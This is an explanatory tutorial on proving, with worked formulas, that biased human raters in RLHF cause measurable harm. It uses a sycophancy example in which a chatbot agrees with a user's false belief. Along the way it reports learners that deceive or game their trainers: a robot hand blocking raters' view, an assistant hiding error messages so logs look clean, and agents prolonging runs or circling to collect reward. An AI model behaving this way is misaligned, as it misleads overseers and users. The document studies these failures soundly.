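# How to prove that biased human trainers harm what a reinforcement learner learns

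## Human trainers, reinforcement learning and the question of proof

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does, so that over many attempts it learns to do more of what scores well. In a board game, the rules supply the score. Nobody can write down a scoring rule for a task such as answering questions helpfully, so developers have people rate the system's outputs, choose between pairs of them or show the system what to do. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and chatbot developers rely on it heavily. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

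Human trainers make mistakes, and many of these mistakes are systematic. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) collect examples in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, trainers judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. They could not tell whether the hand was reaching for an object or merely in front of it, and the robot learned to put its hand in their line of sight to the object. In another, people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. Can anyone go beyond such cases and prove that a systematic mistake by trainers makes the trained system worse, and by how much?

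Researchers can prove that several kinds of bias in human trainers harm what a reinforcement learner learns, and for some they can calculate the exact size of the harm. Each proof assumes something about how the bias behaves, such as which outputs it favours or how strongly. No theorem can show that biased trainers always do harm, because they don't. A trainer who rates every reply to a question two points too high is biased, but this does no harm because the best reply still ranks first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) even found some tasks on which human judgements trained a system better than the task's own score did. They suggest that people may have supplied a signal that was easier to learn from.

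### Policies, returns and regret

The system in training, called the learner, acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state, and a reward function gives a number for how well the step went. The learner chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. Adding up the discounted rewards of a whole run gives the return:

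$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Chance enters both through the policy and through the world, so the fair way to compare policies is by expected return, $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$ over the runs that policy $\pi$ would produce. The regret of a policy is the expected return it gives up:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest expected return. *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the definition in this form. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes regret more loosely, as a comparison with some reference policy, so a regret figure means little until one knows which policy stands on the other side of the subtraction.

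Training with humans also involves two rewards. The true reward measures how good an outcome is, and the learned reward is the score that the training method infers from what the trainers did. Harm means regret in true reward. A learner can have no regret under the learned reward but a great deal under the true reward, and most of the proofs concern this difference.

A chatbot is a simple case of this scheme. The prompt is the state, the whole reply counts as one action, and a single reward arrives at the end. The return is therefore just that reward, with no discounting. Discounting matters for learners that act over many steps, such as robots, or pets in a simulated training task.

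### Rewards, comparisons and demonstrations

The most direct kind of input is a reward given by hand, such as a thumbs-up or a mark out of ten. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define six types of human feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They use least squares to fit a reward function to marks from 1 to 10, so that its totals are as close as possible to the marks. A trainer could instead pass each mark straight to the learner, but, as Christiano and colleagues point out, learners on hard tasks need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a person would have to watch all of it.

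To remedy this, they asked contractors to watch two video clips of the learner, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. They fitted a neural network reward function to those choices and trained the learner on it. Trainers gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward function. Comparisons suit tasks like this one, where people can recognise a good performance but can't demonstrate one.

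People who can do the task themselves can demonstrate it. The learner may copy the demonstrations, or it may infer which reward the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. A demonstration can narrow down the reward further than a comparison does, because the demonstrator has implicitly rejected every other course of action. But nobody observes the rejected alternatives, and a method that guesses them wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

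In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use one formula to model comparisons, demonstrations, and reward and punishment. They treat whatever the trainer does as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward. The set has two members for a comparison, and for a demonstration it contains every course of action the trainer could have shown. They treat reward and punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the trainer had expected it to do. Using one formula helps with proofs because an argument about how trainers depart from it can sometimes be applied to more than one kind of input.

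### From comparisons to a learned reward

With two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r(y_1)$ and $r(y_2)$, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of the choice (the logarithm of the probability of picking $y_1$ divided by the probability of picking $y_2$) equal the difference in reward. The probability of picking $y_1$ is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The method learns a reward by finding the values that make the trainers' recorded choices most probable.

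An occasional wrong choice is therefore not a bias. A one-point gap predicts that trainers will pick the worse reply 27% of the time, and the size of the gap can be estimated from how often they do. If they always picked the better reply, the fitted gap would grow without limit.

The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt does not change the choice probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it does not change the best policy either. A trainer who scores every reply two points too high therefore does no harm.

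Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate a stronger result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, crediting it to Skalse and colleagues. If trainers see everything that happens and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the true return, then unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible run, up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Theorists call a reward identifiable when data can determine it to this extent. The result gives proofs of harm a baseline, because unlimited comparisons from ideal trainers contain all the information the learner needs.

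Limited data can also cause regret. Metz and colleagues simulated trainers who made no errors, and on some robot-walking and swimming tasks the learners still did significantly worse than learners trained on the true reward. Regret alone therefore does not prove that the trainers were at fault.

Real people don't follow the formula either. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a trainer answers at random, because people still make errors when one option is far better. Lang and colleagues say the assumption that people choose according to the formula is false in practice. They still use it as an optimistic assumption, expecting real trainers to cause problems at least as bad as those in their theorems. A mismatch between how a method assumes trainers behave and how they do behave is called misspecification.

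### What training maximises

Given a learned reward, a developer could train the learner to produce whatever scores highest. The usual practice is more cautious, because the learned reward is accurate only for outputs similar to those the trainers judged. The standard objective charges the learner for moving away from its base policy, the policy it had before training on human feedback began. For each prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

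$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The first term is the expected learned reward. The second contains the KL divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to replies that the base policy rarely gives. When the optimisation strength $\beta$ is large, the penalty for departing from the base policy is small, and training pushes hard towards high learned reward.

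Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the objective this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Much of the literature, including Rafailov and colleagues and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), uses the opposite convention and multiplies the divergence by $\beta$, so that a larger $\beta$ keeps the learner closer to where it started. Anyone who compares formulas across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

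The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta \hat r(y)}}{Z}.$$

The new probability of each reply is the base policy's probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reply's learned reward, and divided by the total $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta = 1$, if one reply scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. A reply that the base policy never gives still has a probability of zero, however high its score.

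The proof takes a few lines, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out in full. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi_\beta$ turns it into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the only maximizer.

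This formula makes it possible to calculate harm exactly, because someone who knows the base policy and the learned reward can work out the trained policy by hand. It also shows that trainers' mistakes reach the policy only through $\hat r$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same objective covers training in which answers are checked for correctness, and that only the source of the reward differs.

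This approach requires some idealisation. Working algorithms only approximate the objective, and Shapira and colleagues state that their analysis assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation.

### What counts as formal

A formal result here means a mathematical proof, or a proof or calculation that a machine has checked. An experiment in which a hundred learners got worse after training by biased people establishes harm in those hundred cases, whereas a proof establishes harm in every case that meets its assumptions, though not that any real case meets them.

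An example from Lang and colleagues illustrates how much a proof depends on its assumptions. An assistant installs software and can hide its error messages, and trainers see only the log. A log without errors might mean that the assistant left the system alone, or that an installation failed and the assistant hid the errors. If trainers interpret clean logs optimistically, their comparisons reward hiding errors, and the assistant learns to do it.

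The paper also proves a general version. Suppose that what happened fully determines what trainers see, and that training produces a policy that looks best to them but isn't. Then that policy must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or do both.

If the trainers instead know the learner's exact policy and reason perfectly about its consequences, the value they assign to the policy equals its true value, even though they still see only the log. The discrepancy then disappears. Lang and colleagues regard such trainers as unrealistic, and they are surely right. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but the cases differ in what trainers believe when they see a clean log, which mathematics cannot settle.

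### A false belief and two replies

A small example is enough to compare the methods of proof. A user tells a chatbot something false. The chatbot can correct the user, which has a true reward of 1, or agree, which has a true reward of 0. Before any human feedback, it agrees 30% of the time, so its expected true reward is 0.7. A policy that always corrects the user has an expected true reward of 1, so the chatbot starts with a regret of 0.3.

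Two groups of trainers might now compare the replies:

| | Correct the user | Agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 |
| Base policy's probability | 70% | 30% |
| Choices of accurate trainers | 73% | 27% |
| Choices of biased trainers | 38% | 62% |

These are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements, but the bias is realistic enough. Chatbots' tendency to endorse a user's mistake is called sycophancy, and Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons trainers might encourage it. An agreeing reply can feel kinder or spare the user embarrassment, and some trainers will share the user's misconception.

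The accurate trainers favour correction with log-odds of 1, which equals the difference in true reward, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough of their comparisons recovers the right gap. The biased trainers favour agreement with log-odds of 0.5. The same model fitted to their comparisons scores agreement half a point above correction, although its true reward is one point lower. Training then pushes the chatbot towards agreeing, by an amount that depends on $\beta$.

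## Stating the trainer's bias, the harm and the baseline

The claim that "biased trainers make the chatbot worse" is too vague to be true or false, so nobody can prove it. A provable claim would be, for example, that if trainers act as though every agreeing reply deserved an extra 0.8 points, a chatbot trained at $\beta = 2$ will endorse users' false beliefs about 22% of the time, whereas accurate trainers would have reduced the rate to 5.5%. This claim specifies a bias, a measure of harm and a baseline. Each is a choice that can determine whether the same trainers count as harmful or helpful.

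### Writing the bias as a formula

Random flips are the simplest bias to write down. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe good and bad marks with two error rates. The rate $e_+$ is the probability that a good outcome receives a bad mark, and $e_-$ is the probability that a bad outcome receives a good one. With more than two possible marks, the rates form a table called a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of every mark for every true reward. Comparisons need only one rate. If accurate trainers would pick a reply with probability $p$, trainers who flip a share $\varepsilon$ of their answers pick it with probability

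$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p),$$

which is always closer to 50% as long as $\varepsilon$ is below a half.

A trainer might instead favour some feature of a reply, such as its length or its agreement with the user. The usual formula adds a fixed bonus $b$, so that the trainer responds to $r(y) + b\,A(y)$, where $A(y)$ is 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues use such an indicator for whether a reply endorses the user's stance, regardless of whether the stance is true. The trainers who chose agreement 62% of the time in the correct-or-agree example behave as if $b = 1.5$, which raises the value of agreement from 0 to 1.5, half a point above correction.

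Comparisons about false beliefs can't always show whether trainers flip their answers or give agreement a bonus, because both can produce exactly the same data. Suppose the user is wrong and trainers choose the correction 55% of the time, where accurate trainers would choose it 73% of the time. Flipping 39% of accurate answers would produce that rate, and so would giving agreement a bonus of 0.8. But when the user is right, so that agreeing has a true reward of 1 and contradicting has a true reward of 0, the trainers who flip answers choose agreement 55% of the time, and the trainers who give the bonus choose it 86% of the time.

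Other trainers are accurate except on certain cases, such as questions about a subject they don't know. For a chatbot, this limits the harm. If trainers err on 5% of prompts, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the errors don't spread to other prompts through the neural network, the average loss is at most 0.05. This limit doesn't apply to a robot, because it can steer itself into the states where trainers misjudge it.

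Trainers can also want the right thing and predict the wrong consequences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write a false belief as a mistaken set of transition probabilities $P^*$, so that the trainer values an action at

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^*(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the state that follows. They write short-sightedness as a discount factor that is too low. With a factor of 0.5 in place of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts as 0.001 of its value and not 0.35.

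Two other models of bias assume less about the form of the mistakes. A budget model limits only the total deviation over training, for example $\sum_t |\tilde r_t - r_t| \le C$, where $\tilde r_t$ is the mark that the trainer gives at step $t$. A strategic model assumes that trainers give whatever answers move the final policy closest to what they want. These answers depend on the training method and on the other trainers, so a formula in $r$ alone cannot describe them.

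Whichever formula one chooses, one also has to state whether trainers err independently. If five people each flip 20% of their answers independently, a majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five give agreement the same bonus, voting does not remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push many raters in the same direction, and that quality checks based on agreement between raters will then miss the bias.

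### When the learner is wrong about the trainer's options

Sometimes the trainer makes no mistake but the learner misinterprets the answer. Most methods assume that people compare two clips by their total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. In one of their examples, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash in the first hasn't happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second. A learner that assumes they compare totals will infer the wrong reward from this sensible choice.

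*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about what the trainer could have done. For example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, fuller packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

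The same thing can happen to a chatbot that learns from demonstrations. A trainer who shares the user's misconception can't write the correction, so they will write a reply that agrees with the user. If the method assumes that the trainer could have written either reply, it will infer that the trainer prefers agreement. Having trainers compare replies largely avoids this problem because they see both.

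A small calculation shows why some of these errors are mild and others reverse the inference. A robot watches a trainer demonstrate a route across a grid with patches of lava. It starts with even odds on whether a lava square costs one point or earns one point. The trainer can show only two routes, one across a single lava square and one across five, and shows the shorter crossing. Under Jeon, Milli and Dragan's exponential formula, the robot's conclusion depends on which routes it assumes the trainer had:

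| Lava squares on the routes the robot assumes | Probability it gives to "lava costs points" |
|---|---|
| 1 or 5 (the truth) | 98% |
| 0, 1 or 5 | 94% |
| 0 or 1 | 27% |

Adding an imaginary lava-free route makes the demonstration look slightly odd, because a trainer who disliked lava should have taken it. The robot still has good evidence that the trainer dislikes lava, since the trainer turned down the route with five squares of lava. If the robot leaves out the five-square route, the trainer seems to have picked the worst route available, and the robot concludes that lava is probably good.

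Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated gridworlds. They ran 24 trials for each kind of error and measured how much return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the trainer's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind. The mean loss was 0.23 when the robot assumed all of the trainer's options plus a better one, and 2.06 when it assumed a better option and also missed some of the real ones. One trial of the latter kind reached 24.7. They also simulated a more lifelike bias, in which the trainer considered only routes that end at the goal. The robot assumed the trainer had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and it lost 0.67.

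They also prove that mismatched options can do no harm on average. Let $R(C)$ be the true return the robot earns if it interprets the demonstration using the set of options $C$. If the trainer's real options are $C_1$ and the robot assumes $C_2$, the loss is $R(C_1) - R(C_2)$. If the sets are swapped, the loss is $R(C_2) - R(C_1)$, which is the same amount with the opposite sign. When both arrangements are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. The proof requires the trainer to make the same choice from either set.

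The symmetry condition is hard to meet with human bias. Shoppers overlook dull packets that robots can see, but robots rarely miss packets that shoppers notice. Freedman and colleagues accept that random sets of options are unrealistic and suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options. In their trials, when the best option was open to both sides, this helped by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 trials. That is no evidence of a real benefit, but it does suggest that this error is mild.

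### Measuring the harm

Regret is the obvious measure when someone can assign a number to every outcome. In the correct-or-agree example, a chatbot that agrees 22% of the time has a regret of 0.22.

Nobody can list the true reward of every reply a real chatbot might give, but people can often recognise a particular bad behaviour. Shapira and colleagues measure how often the policy endorses a false belief conveyed in the prompt. In the small example, this frequency equals the regret because each agreement lowers the reward by exactly one point. The two can also move in opposite directions. For example, a chatbot that disputed everything its users said, even when they were right, would have a sycophancy score of zero but high regret.

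Some theorems measure the distance between the true reward and the learned reward. Hong and colleagues do this because people may reuse a learned reward in a new environment, and some environments greatly amplify small disagreements between rewards. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the learner's model of the trainer can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a trainer who behaves strangely at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they think real trainers are unlikely to do.

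Regret can be large even when the distance between the learned and true rewards is small, partly because a large error on a rare reply adds little to the average. Suppose the chatbot has a third possible reply, an invented quotation that supports the user. The base policy produces it once in a thousand times, and its true reward is 0. The learned reward is exact for the other two replies but gives this one 10 points. The average error over the base policy's replies is then only 0.01. At $\beta = 2$, however, training multiplies the weight of the invented quotation by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the chatbot will produce almost nothing else.

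Errors also add up over a run. If the learned reward is 0.02 too high at every step of some course of action and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted error can reach 2.

The distance between two rewards also depends on their scale, so it can be a misleading measure of how differently they rank policies. The rewards $R$ and $1000R$ are far apart but rank all policies identically. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show the opposite case by multiplying any reward $R$ that isn't constant by a tiny number $\epsilon$. The rewards $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ are very close but rank policies in opposite orders, so a learner that maximises one finds the worst policy under the other. Its regret is still tiny because the rewards are tiny, so Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the difference in return between the best and the worst policy.

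Their own distance measure, STARC, first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, then puts both rewards on the same scale. It is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They tested it on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments, where one version of it had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier measure from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). A result about reward distance therefore still needs a theorem that connects that particular distance to regret.

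### Choosing the baseline

Whether the trainers who prefer the correction 55% of the time do harm depends on the comparison, because they leave the chatbot agreeing less often than the base policy but more often than accurate trainers would. The base policy agrees 30% of the time, so the odds of agreement start at $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$. Accurate trainers teach a reward that is one point higher for correction than for agreement. At $\beta = 2$, training on that reward multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{-2}$, which lowers them to 0.058, a probability of about 5.5%. The 55% trainers produce a reward gap of only $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$, so training multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.4}$ and the chatbot ends up agreeing about 22% of the time.

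These trainers improved on the base policy's 30%, but they did much worse than accurate trainers would have. Even accurate trainers leave a regret of 0.055 compared with a policy that never agrees. The penalty for leaving the base policy causes that regret, not the trainers.

Shapira and colleagues use the base policy as their baseline and ask when training makes sycophancy more common. This baseline suits a developer who is deciding whether to train on the data. To isolate the effect of bias, one should compare with accurate trainers, using the same method, amount of data and $\beta$.

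Even that comparison depends on $\beta$. A developer who raised it to about 10 would get 5.5% agreement from the 55% trainers too, because their bias shrinks the gap between the replies without reversing it. The higher $\beta$ would also exaggerate any other errors in the learned reward. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help with trainers who prefer agreement, because it makes the chatbot agree more. A claim that holds for every $\beta$ is therefore stronger than one about a single value.

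Freedman and colleagues used another baseline, a robot that interprets the same demonstration with the correct set of options. Regret against this baseline can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes leads to a better policy by luck.

### Errors that do no harm

Suppose trainers mark every step 0 or 1. They mark a true 1 as 1 with probability 0.9 and a true 0 as 1 with probability 0.2. The expected mark is then 0.9 for a true 1 and 0.2 for a true 0, and one formula covers both cases:

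$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = 0.2 + 0.7\,r.$$

Adding up the discounted marks over a run gives policy $\pi$ an expected return of

$$\tilde J(\pi) = 0.7\,J(\pi) + 0.2\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots).$$

If every run has the same length, or if runs never end, the second term is the same for all policies, so neither adding it nor multiplying by 0.7 changes their order. The policy with the highest expected mark therefore also has the highest true return, even though trainers mismark a tenth of the good steps and a fifth of the bad ones.

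In general the multiplier is $1 - e_+ - e_-$, so the proof requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1. If their sum is exactly 1, the marks contain no information, and if it is above 1, they reverse the ranking. The rates must also be the same for every outcome with the same true reward. If trainers are lenient towards agreement and mark an agreeing reply as 1 with probability 0.95, its expected mark exceeds the correction's 0.9, so the best policy under the marks is to agree.

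Noisy marks also slow learning. Wang, Liu and Li prove a bound in which the number of samples grows in proportion to $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$, which is about 2 here. Their method corrects the marks before the learner uses them. With these error rates, it replaces each 1 with $8/7$ and each 0 with $-2/7$, so that the corrected marks equal the true reward on average. The error rates must be known or estimated to make this correction.

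Uncorrected noise leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still harm a chatbot trained with a KL penalty. Such a chatbot stops short of the best policy by an amount that depends on the size of the reward gap. If the learned reward is the average mark, the gap between correcting and agreeing shrinks from 1 to 0.7. At $\beta = 2$ the chatbot then agrees 9.6% of the time, compared with 5.5% under accurate marks. Raising $\beta$ to about 2.9 brings the rate back to 5.5%.

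Some inconsistency in trainers' choices can even help the learner. Knox and colleagues consider a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability, where losing scores −10 points and declining scores 0. Trainers who always prefer the better outcome rank winning above declining and declining above losing, whether a win is worth 9 points or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth 11, so these trainers' consistent choices never reveal the best action. If their choices wavered more when outcomes were close in value, they would reveal it.

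### When the learner controls how long a run lasts

The added constant of 0.2 is harmless only if the learner can't collect more of it by prolonging the run. For example, a robot might be able to finish its task for a true reward of 1, which ends the run, or wander for a true reward of 0 per step. With the error rates above, finishing has an expected mark of 0.9. Wandering has an expected mark of 0.2 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, wandering forever has an expected discounted total of $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$. The best policy under the marks is therefore never to finish, and the robot loses the whole true reward of 1.

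*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best. The proof sums the constant over an infinite run, so it doesn't cover tasks that the learner can end.

Comparisons cause a related problem when the clips are of equal length, as they usually are. Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine the constant. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid where the learner loses 1 point at each step until it reaches the goal. If the learned reward is 2 points too high at each step, the learner gains 1 point per step instead, and the best policy is to avoid the goal. Unlimited comparisons of whole runs avoid this problem because the only constant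 they leave unknown is added once per run instead of at every step.

Experiments have produced the same failure without any biased trainers. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies methods that infer a reward from demonstrations. When rewards were always positive, learners ran every episode to the time limit and failed the task in every environment. With negative rewards, they did better if completing the task was the only way to end an episode. If there were other ways to end it, they stopped early and succeeded less often. Because a single test can hide such a fault, *DERAIL* (2020) pairs two versions of a three-state task, one in which every step earns a point and one in which every step loses a point. A learner that tends to stop early looks good when steps lose points and bad when they earn them.

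One remedy is to make all runs equally long. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes adding steps with zero reward after each run ends, which gives the learned reward a fixed point of reference. The correct-or-agree chatbot doesn't need this, because every reply is a single step.

### Praise that cancels out

Trainers often reward progress before a task is complete, and this can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a line towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point with each move. Someone then adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. Going forward and back now earns $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$ point, so without discounting the bicycle does best by repeating this forever. In 1998, researchers had the same problem with a learner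 that they rewarded for cycling towards a goal but did not punish for cycling away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The remedy is to take the 3 points back whenever the bicycle moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward of every move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

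$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. Over the first $n$ steps of a run, the discounted additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms of the sum cancel because the learner gains each intermediate state's potential on arrival and loses the same discounted amount on departure. If the run never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the policy does not affect the starting state. A trainer who praises progress and criticises backsliding according to this formula therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, however much praise they give.

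The added constant from the noisy marks is a special case of shaping. Setting $\Phi = -b/(1-\gamma)$ in every state adds $b$ at every step. In a run that ends after $n$ steps, the leftover term $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$ depends on $n$, so the constant can lead a learner to prolong the run. Shaping in general has the same weakness. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the original proof covers only runs that never end or that finish in a single absorbing state, which the learner can never leave. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows that if runs can end in several places, the leftover term can change the best policy, because it depends on where the run stopped. Setting the potential to zero at every possible ending removes this term.

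Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one environment. Skalse and colleagues cite a sharper result for a fixed environment with endless runs. Two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if you can turn one into the other by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and changes that average to zero over the possible next states. Someone who can write a trainer's bias as a change in the reward can use this result to test whether the bias affects the ranking.

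### Matching the claim to the proof

The wording of a claim determines how much proof it needs. One example is enough to show that a bias can do harm, but showing that the harm never exceeds 0.1 takes an argument that covers every case.

| Claim | Example | Proof it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This bias does this much harm in this setting | Trainers who prefer the correction 55% of the time leave agreement at 22% when $\beta = 2$ | Exact calculation of the trained policy |
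| This kind of bias can reverse what the learner learns | The robot that concludes lava is good | One counterexample, worked out in full |
| This kind of error never changes the best policy | Constant error rates in runs of equal length; potential-based praise | Proof that the error preserves the ranking of policies |
| These errors cancel out on average | Mismatched options that are equally likely in either direction | Symmetry argument over a stated distribution of errors |
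| A bias of this size costs at most this much | A learned reward within a given STARC distance of the true one | Upper bound for every case that meets the assumptions |
| No learning method can avoid this cost | Two true rewards that lead trainers to give identical answers | Lower bound, showing that no policy does well under both rewards |
| Total harm over training stays below a limit | Trainers with a fixed budget of deviation | Upper bound on regret added up over all rounds of training |
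| Trainers gain by answering dishonestly | A trainer who exaggerates to outweigh the others | Comparison of the trainer's payoff from honest and dishonest answers |

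## Calculating exactly how biased comparisons shift a policy

In the correct-or-agree example, biased trainers choose agreement with a false belief 62% of the time. Shapira and colleagues give a formula that helps predict how often a chatbot trained on those choices will agree. Given a known learned reward, the formula calculates how much training changes any behaviour. The researchers then trace the learned reward back to the trainers' choices.

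### The change as a covariance

Let $g(y)$ be any bounded number that describes a reply $y$, such as 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Write $w(y) = e^{\beta \hat r(y)}$ for the weight that training at strength $\beta$ gives to a reply. By the formula for the trained policy, the average of $g$ after training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,w]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w].$$

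Subtracting the base policy's average of $g$ from both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, w)}{Z}.$$

This is the paper's Theorem 1. Training makes the behaviour measured by $g$ more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that among the base policy's replies, those with a high $g$ tend to have a high weight $e^{\beta \hat r}$.

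The theorem holds for any bounded $g$, so we can set $g$ equal to the true reward. The formula then gives the change in expected true reward. Training does harm compared with the base policy exactly when the true reward has a negative covariance with the weights.

### Agreeing and correcting replies

Suppose every reply either agrees with the false belief or corrects it. Let $p$ be the base policy's probability of agreeing, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. The covariance formula becomes

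$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

The same result is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

In the example, the biased trainers teach a reward that is half a point higher for agreement, so we can score correction 0 and agreement 0.5. At $\beta = 2$, $m_1$ is $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and $m_0$ is 1. The odds of agreeing rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so the probability rises from the base policy's 30% to 54%. The covariance formula gives the same increase of 24 percentage points, since $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1.72 / 1.52 \approx 0.24$.

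| $\beta$ | Agreement after biased trainers | Agreement after accurate trainers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 14% |
| 2 | 54% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.8% |

At $\beta = 2$ the biased trainers lower the chatbot's expected true reward from 0.70 to 0.46, while accurate trainers would have raised it to about 0.94. The bias therefore reduces the expected true reward by about 0.48, twice the 0.24 drop from the base policy.

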